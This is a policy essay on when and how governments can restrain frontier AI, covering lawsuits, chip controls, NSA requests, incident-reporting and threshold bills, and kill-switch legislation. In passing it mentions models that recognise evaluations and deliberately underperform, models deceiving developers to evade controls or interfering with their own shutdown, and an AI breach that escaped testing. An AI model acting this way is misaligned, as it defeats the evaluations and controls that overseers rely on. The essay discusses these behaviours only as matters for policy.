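Liability suits usually seek money after an injury. On 12 November, however, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The complaint cites cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' acknowledgments that their technology could someday destroy humanity.

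The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties sue over business practices that break another law. They accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with other people's property, such as computer systems. The practices they call unlawful include letting AI systems improve themselves and trying to build superintelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), a report on a small news site. By mid-November no company had filed a response and no court had ruled.

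To sue under this law, the groups must show that they have lost money or property themselves. They say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat, an argument California's Supreme Court accepted from a doctors' association in 2023. Winning the case would be harder than qualifying to sue. No statute forbids building superintelligence, and a state judge would probably hesitate to halt a trillion-dollar industry under a general law on business practices. A narrower order, such as one on how companies contain agents during tests, seems more achievable. Even if the suit fails, it could force internal documents to be made public.

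### Chips and government contracts

Even a model that nobody can recall needs chips to run. Chips are easier to control than files because only a few manufacturers make them and a large data centre is impossible to hide. The Commerce Department has regularly restricted sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China through private letters like the one it sent to Anthropic. Local governments can refuse a data centre a building permit or a grid connection.

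These controls can delay the next model and limit how many copies of the current one run at once, but chips already in a data centre keep working unless the government also orders its owner to switch them off. The companies that could lose the most from such an order are among the richest in the world.

Governments can also stop buying a developer's products. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude, and Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons. In March the Pentagon declared Claude a supply-chain risk and ordered its removal within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Allowing that much time suggests that the Pentagon depended on Claude even though it considered the model a danger to national security.

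The courts have split. In March, a federal judge in San Francisco said the government could choose not to use Anthropic's products but seemed to be punishing the company for its criticism, DW reported. She temporarily blocked the label, and a ruling in August also favored Anthropic. But in September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under a separate statute.

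Anthropic completed its record share sale eight weeks after losing the Pentagon as a customer, so purchasing looks like a weak tool against a developer with this many other customers. The government was also using its purchasing power to try to remove Anthropic's safety limits, and power over an established firm makes the public safer only if the officials who hold it want to use it for that purpose.

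### Quiet requests

The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, seems to have slowed the three leading American developers without a formal order. In the autumn, their unreleased models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused this research at the NSA's request, according to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News. The story relies on two anonymous sources. Both said that Google's work stopped in November, and one said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October.

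On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and begun adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not mention a pause, and they endorsed the view that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

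The NSA is considering firmer rules, including requiring security clearances for sensitive work and letting the agency see significant findings first. Nobody has said what law would authorize them. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, expects the effort to fail because foreign companies will do the research anyway: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." The US government tried to restrict encryption software in the 1990s and gave up.

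VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" and approves of it. If the report is right, informal pressure has stopped a frontier model before its release, which no Western legislature has managed. This pressure resembles the way Chinese ministries summon a company and hand it a list of requests.

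But a request works only if the company wants to keep the government's goodwill. Because the request is secret, outsiders can't tell whether officials stopped the right models, and a company with a good complaint has no decision to appeal. The NSA's request also couldn't undo what the researchers had already learned. The remedy is to replace the weak encryption. The two companies expect to finish replacing theirs in the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned.

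### A loan book and a released capability

The case for letting AI developers grow and restraining them later assumes that the danger from AI would shrink by itself once regulators stepped in, much as it does when they stop an online lender from making new loans. Suppose a lender has 120 billion yuan outstanding in one-year loans, spread evenly over the months. If regulators forbid new lending, 10 billion yuan falls due each month, and after a year only the loans that borrowers failed to repay remain. Savers may still have lost a great deal, as they did on China's peer-to-peer platforms.

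| What the government wants to withdraw | How it can shrink | What stays behind |
|---|---|---|
| A loan book | Borrowers repay as loans fall due | Unpaid loans and savers' losses |
| A hosted model | The developer turns off access | Customers' outputs, and the parameters |
| An open-weight model | Each owner deletes a copy | Every copy whose owner refuses |
| A published method of attack | Defenders replace what it can break | The method, and any system not yet replaced |

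A hosted model is easier to withdraw than a loan book: Anthropic needed one evening, while the lender in the example needs a year. The fintech comparison therefore works fairly well for the products most people use, such as chatbots and AI companions. It also works for the ordinary loans that finance the data centres.

The comparison with winding down a lender fails when a few copies of a model can do most of the damage. A lender that has wound down 99% of its loans has removed about 99% of the risk, because nobody can lose more on a loan than the amount lent. But if an open-weight model could help someone make a biological weapon, persuading 99% of its owners to delete it might remove hardly any of the risk.

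Withdrawing one developer's model also does not stop its competitors from developing the same capability. The Reuters story on the NSA cites estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. On those estimates, a capability that Washington withdrew in June could be available from a foreign developer by September, perhaps as an open-weight download.

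## What can be put in place early so that later action stays possible?

The Commerce Department had two of Anthropic's models switched off in one evening in June 2026, but it had to stretch its export rules to do so. Congress could have written a clearer power into law in advance without deciding when anyone should use it. A government can take this middle course between regulating early and regulating late by creating powers and gathering knowledge now, then deciding on restrictions when it knows more about the harms.

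### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, make a detailed case for this course. They start from four assumptions:

1. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, could really arrive within ten years.
2. Nobody can say with any confidence what it will be able to do, what good or harm will follow, or how society should handle it.
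3. A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Building the institutions for that oversight takes years, so a government cannot wait until the technology exists.

Someone who would rather wait to regulate could accept the first three, so the argument depends heavily on the fourth. China's antitrust bureau fined Alibaba with only about 40 officials, which suggests that late action doesn't always need a large staff. But those officials were looking for exclusive contracts, which any competition lawyer can recognise. Judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon requires people who know how to test models, and private companies sometimes pay such people many times a government salary.

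Most of Winter and Bullock's measures give the government information and expertise. Developers would publish their safety policies, confidentially report more sensitive findings to a federal office, and later submit to outside audits. Employees who warned that office of a serious danger would have legal protection even if their company had broken no law. Congress would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, a permanent legal basis and more money. The government would also write security standards for developers, since it can't control a model that a foreign intelligence service has already stolen.

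Winter and Bullock's proposal is "radical" because it would have governments spend almost without limit. They argue that even a 5% chance of improving a change as big as the Industrial Revolution would justify the cost many times over. This argument holds for money, but they also apply it to political capital, which is scarcer. A legislator who spends a year winning a reporting law may have little influence left to pass a law that allows action based on the reports.

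Winter and Bullock estimate that Britain's AI Security Institute has about ten times the funding of its US counterpart. But Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman point out in *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) that Britain had not regulated the development of frontier AI, and that the government elected in 2024 on a promise to do so had yet to act. They propose a flexible, principles-based regulator for the most advanced systems.

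Winter and Bullock reject a hands-off policy because they think it makes sense only if AI stays fairly ordinary. They compare AI to nuclear technology. Governments arguably overregulated nuclear power, causing many early deaths from air pollution, but hardly anyone wants private citizens to be allowed to buy nuclear weapons. If AI becomes as important to armies as nuclear weapons are, governments will step in whatever their philosophy, and an unprepared government is likely to regulate harshly or incompetently.

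They also oppose strict rules now, such as banning AI research or licensing only systems already proven safe. Governments are bad at predicting technology. Congress regulated home taping in 1992, but the personal computer made the law mostly obsolete almost immediately. Bad rules are also hard to undo. Winter and Bullock add that authoritarian states would continue any research that democracies banned, and that powerful AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war as well as cause a disaster.

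They leave out wider emergency powers because a government could abuse them, and cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as an example. The concern is reasonable, but the omission leaves a gap in the strategy. As the earlier example of a technology with unknown harms showed, discovering a harm does not help a government that has no way to stop it.

### Who should hold the powers

Callander describes regulation as a race against a growing interest group. One of the two remedies suggested in *Regulating AI* is to shield the regulator by giving an independent agency authority over AI before the industry is strong. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the US Senate, so an industry needs 41 senators to stop Congress from creating an agency but 60 to abolish it. Callander asks how finance would look today if the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had existed before the lending abuses of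 the 2000s.

The bureau's recent troubles show how weak this protection can be. Congress cut its funding through a budget bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority. An agency can therefore keep its legal powers but lose the money and staff it needs to use them.

A smaller step is to name an existing agency as the AI regulator now. Where several agencies have overlapping authority, companies can look for the friendliest one, which Callander calls venue shopping. The bills before Congress in 2026 could produce such an overlap. One (U.S. Congress, 2026) would create an AI Risk Board inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. Others would give powers to a new under secretary of commerce, the Secretary of Homeland Security or an entirely new department. The choice of agency also affects whether lawyers, economists or engineers make the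 decisions.

Callander's other remedy is to shape the industry so that market power does not become political power. Money, a large workforce and a message the public likes can all bring political influence, and a government could keep them in separate firms. It might, for instance, stop frontier developers from owning data centres that give them employees in distant districts. Callander hopes that firms in a divided industry would also lobby against each other and tell officials things about the technology that a united industry would hide.

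AI companies are already somewhat divided, since donors linked to OpenAI and Anthropic funded opposing super PACs in 2026. But firms that disagree about safety laws may unite against a rule that would cost all of them money. Keeping companies separate is also much easier than splitting them up after they combine, as the nine years it took to break up AT&T suggest.

### Incident reports

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would give the Commerce Department 180 days to decide which models to cover. Developers of those models would have to report dangerous activity within seven days of discovering it, and the department would pass the most serious cases to congressional leaders, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*.

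The FRONTIER Act, the bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, shortens the deadline to 72 hours. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the bill, observes that three of the bill's four kinds of reportable incident require no harm. One is the theft of a model's parameters, which California's law counts only if somebody is hurt. Another is when a model, outside a planned test, deceives its developer to get around controls.

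Reports achieve little if nobody has to act on them. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) proposes a government clearinghouse that would sort reports by severity and send each to a group of specialists. Separate groups would handle cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, and theft or sabotage. Each group would have a plan agreed beforehand, such as isolating a network or cutting off access, so that nobody would have to work out who was responsible for responding during an emergency.

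A new president can block a reporting requirement that rests only on executive action. The Biden administration proposed a rule that, by Winter and Bullock's estimate, would have required about five companies to each send the Commerce Department one email every few months. The companies did not object to the basic idea. Some conservatives objected to the rule's legal basis, a law on defence production, and the government dropped the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

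A statute would be harder to remove, but the Commerce Department could still choose to cover very few models, and a developer could interpret "dangerous activity" narrowly. Few voters would notice either decision, and Culpepper's work suggests that business is most likely to get its way when voters aren't paying attention.

### Thresholds that trigger duties

With a threshold, a legislature can pass a duty now and have it apply only once a developer or model reaches a certain point. The FRONTIER Act has three tiers, each adding to the duties of the one below, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill counts money over the previous 36 months.

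| Developer | Test | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; pass a yearly audit |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed outside body to assess its safety measures continuously |

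No official has to decide that a company has become dangerous, so there is no such decision to lobby over. But a developer that spent $5 billion on training and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, because the higher ones also require revenue. The summary says that the under secretary could raise the thresholds, but mentions no power to lower them. Winter and Bullock's example shows why the power to lower them matters. California's SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of its passage, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million.

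Winter and Bullock also recommend "if-then" rules, which tie a duty to an event. For example, a law could say that if independent testers find a model gives serious help with a biological weapon, its developer may not release it until its safeguards pass a second test. Legislators would vote on the rule before any company had a product at stake. If a model later failed the test, the industry would have to change an existing law to avoid the restriction, which is usually harder than stopping a new one.

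The legislature could still postpone such a rule, as the EU did with its duties for high-risk systems. Developers could also try to keep a dangerous result from appearing in the tests. Mehta cites evidence that frontier models sometimes recognise an evaluation and deliberately underperform, so a trigger may fail even if the developer is honest.

Automatic rules make most sense for harms that are fast or irreversible. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the example of a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, which leaves little time to respond. A biased system for approving loans does its damage more slowly, so officials can learn from such cases and adjust the rules, although people are unfairly refused loans in the meantime.

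### Limits on the pace of scaling

Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend a speed limit that changes with the evidence. Two bills from Senator Bernie Sanders would limit the pace of AI more bluntly. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would forbid building new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. The ban would end only if that law "expressly terminates the moratorium", according to the text quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders introduced with Representative Greg Casar in September, would pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules.

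When the AI industry opposes a bill, it normally wins if Congress does nothing. Under a moratorium on new data centres, inaction would leave the limit in place, so the industry would need a law to lift it and might accept a fairly strict one. But the moratorium would continue even if the evidence became reassuring. It would also leave existing data centres running, and engineers could keep improving the models in them.

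Opponents would most likely defeat a moratorium by passing a weak law that satisfied its terms. Data-centre builders, power companies and construction workers would have reason to want such a law quickly. The pause in the superintelligence bill depends instead on the new department, so an administration that disliked the pause could end it by writing lenient rules.

Mehta's proposal is closer to a moving limit. An index would track how fast the leading developers' models were gaining capability and reach, and safety requirements would tighten when those gains sped up and relax when they slowed. The requirements could include a cap on how fast a developer deploys a system. Mehta expects that rules that visibly relax will survive changes of government better than rules that only tighten. Officials would have to respond to the index in public, but they would still decide whether to change the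 requirements, so a president who controlled them could prevent any tightening.

### Supervising developers like banks

Bank regulators make a bank hold more capital as its risks grow, usually without waiting for it to fail or banning it from lending. Mehta adapts this system, including the international standards known as Basel III, to the models that developers use inside their own companies, which are often more capable than the ones on sale and subject to fewer rules.

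The counterpart of a bank's risky assets is "effective compute-at-risk":

compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach.

Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the level of the most autonomous or most widely used system in the industry. In a hypothetical example, a developer trains a model with 10^27 operations, and the model has an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.1. Multiplying the three figures gives a score of 8 × 10^25. If the developer then connects the model to most of its internal systems and raises its reach to 0.5, the score rises fivefold without any new training. A model sealed inside a test environment would score almost zero, so Mehta sets a minimum reach for very capable models. OpenAI's breach in July 2026 supports that choice.

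Two other measures would record how well people had tested the model and how consistently it behaved under pressure. Testing hours would count for less when the tester had little access or independence. With Mehta's illustrative weights, 1,000 hours by a fully independent expert who can only send the model questions count as 200. A high-risk or poorly tested model would face stronger controls, such as network isolation, fewer tools, slower deployment or more audits. The most important developers would face stricter company-wide requirements and would have to plan how to shut a model down.

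Developers would have a reason to manipulate these scores. Banks have done the same with their own risk estimates, so regulators now require that a bank's own calculation of its risky assets not fall below 72.5% of what a standard formula gives. Mehta suggests standard scoring tables and outside audits for AI. But an auditor assessing a model's "autonomy" would lack the checks available for a bank, whose accounts have to balance and whose debts investors constantly reprice. A central bank can also rescue a failing bank by lending it money, which wouldn't stop a runaway AI system. Mehta concedes that the ratios could give false assurance, and wants to test them in exercises first.

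The scheme would start as a voluntary pilot, so any developer could block it by staying out. If Congress later made the scheme compulsory, a developer could go to court to challenge its designation as systemically important. A new administration could also loosen the criteria. Mehta notes that in 2023 American regulators tightened their method for designating important financial institutions, and that a 2026 proposal would partly reverse that change.

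Graded controls may fail, so supervisors also need a last resort. Two House bills from July 2026 would provide one. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large developers to keep the technical ability to restrict or shut down their models, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. The FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce a similar power.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
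|---|---|---|
| When an official may act | On finding a present or impending catastrophic risk | After finding that an incident has occurred |
| Models used only inside the company | Covered | Apparently not covered |
| How long an order lasts | 45 days at first, then 90 days, renewable on a new finding | No limit stated |
| Challenges | Hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order; federal courts | Appeal to the Secretary, which does not suspend the order; federal court |
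| Maximum penalty for disobeying an order | $10 million a day | $20 million a day |

The FRONTIER Act's power is partly ex ante, because the Secretary could act while a danger was still approaching. The Kill Switch Act's emergency power is ex post, although its list of incidents includes some that cause no damage, such as a model interfering with its own shutdown. The Kill Switch Act also excludes anything that happens during "structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that its breach, which became public the week the bill was introduced, began in such a test.

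Neither power would work on copies of an open-weight model. Under both bills, a cabinet member could also block any action by not issuing an order. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* describes this as the catch in the Kill Switch Act. The FRONTIER Act would also make its procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophe. That would prevent another improvised order like the one in June, but leave no alternative if the Secretary of Commerce refused to act.

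None of these bills is close to becoming law. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills got through committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, one of the Kill Switch Act's sponsors, praised the sponsors for confronting the problem "before a crisis forces the question", whereas Congress passed Dodd-Frank and the 1938 drug law only after a crisis.

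### Would anyone use the powers?

The superintelligence bill's sponsors want a permanent ban rather than leaving the decision to later officials. According to the summary *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the ban would cover systems that match or exceed human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, and systems that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the ban would also cover systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans or modify their own functions.

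In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders accuses Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta of taking no meaningful steps to back up promises to stop if their models became too dangerous. Mehta notes that Anthropic's 2026 policy replaced its commitment to pause with safety roadmaps and risk reports. If a company won't stop when its own rule requires it to, an official under pressure from that company may not stop it either.

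This objection has some historical support. The FTC let Facebook buy Instagram, and China's antitrust authorities took five years to act on JD.com's complaint about Alibaba. But officials did eventually use those laws, and would have had far fewer ways to act without them. The objection is strongest against powers that depend on one official's judgment, and weaker against a threshold or an if-then rule, which takes effect unless somebody stops it.

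A ban has its own timing problem. Its definition of superintelligence is so broad that it may already cover some models on sale, and the government would have to decide which ones as soon as the ban passed. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill but that it faced long odds in Congress. Winter and Bullock think sweeping bans are bad policy and politically unrealistic, but they argue that their own measures deserve support in the meantime from people who want a ban. That is good advice as long as legislators don't assume that a reporting law settles the matter.

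### Would officials use them too much?

Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer, favours what he calls "permissionless innovation". As Winter and Bullock describe it, government would mostly enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards. People who share this view fear that an agency with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that elected politicians can supervise the agency and that collecting information gives it little power to abuse.

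Their reply works for reports and tests, but not for shutdown orders, which do give the government power to coerce developers. A better answer is that the government already has such power. In 2026 it used export controls and a supply-chain label against Anthropic, although Congress had designed neither for that purpose. A law that requires written reasons, an expiry date and a court hearing could protect a developer better than having no AI law, but only if the government could not use the older powers instead. This is an argument for the FRONTIER Act's exclusive procedure.

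The industry might also capture a new agency. Only a handful of firms build frontier AI, and Curl and Rozenshtein cite the legal scholar Tim Wu's argument that concentrated industries gain outsized lobbying power and capture their regulators. Callander thinks a new AI agency is less likely to be captured than an old one, but acknowledges the risk. Mehta proposes safeguards that include a waiting period before officials may join a developer, public records of private meetings, and enough in-house experts to check companies' claims.

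Outside auditors can be captured too. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would hire their own safety auditors, so a strict auditor might lose business to a lenient one. The bill would address this through government licences and a yearly report to Congress on whether the auditors remain independent of the industry.

Safeguards against government abuse can make it easier for an industry to block regulation. Mehta would have the whole system expire unless the legislature periodically renewed it, so that a government that misused it would have to justify keeping it. But an industry that could never have gotten the law repealed would then only need to block its renewal. The FRONTIER Act instead puts an expiry date on each shutdown order, which limits what a hostile official can do to a developer without giving the industry regular chances to end the government's power to issue such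 orders.
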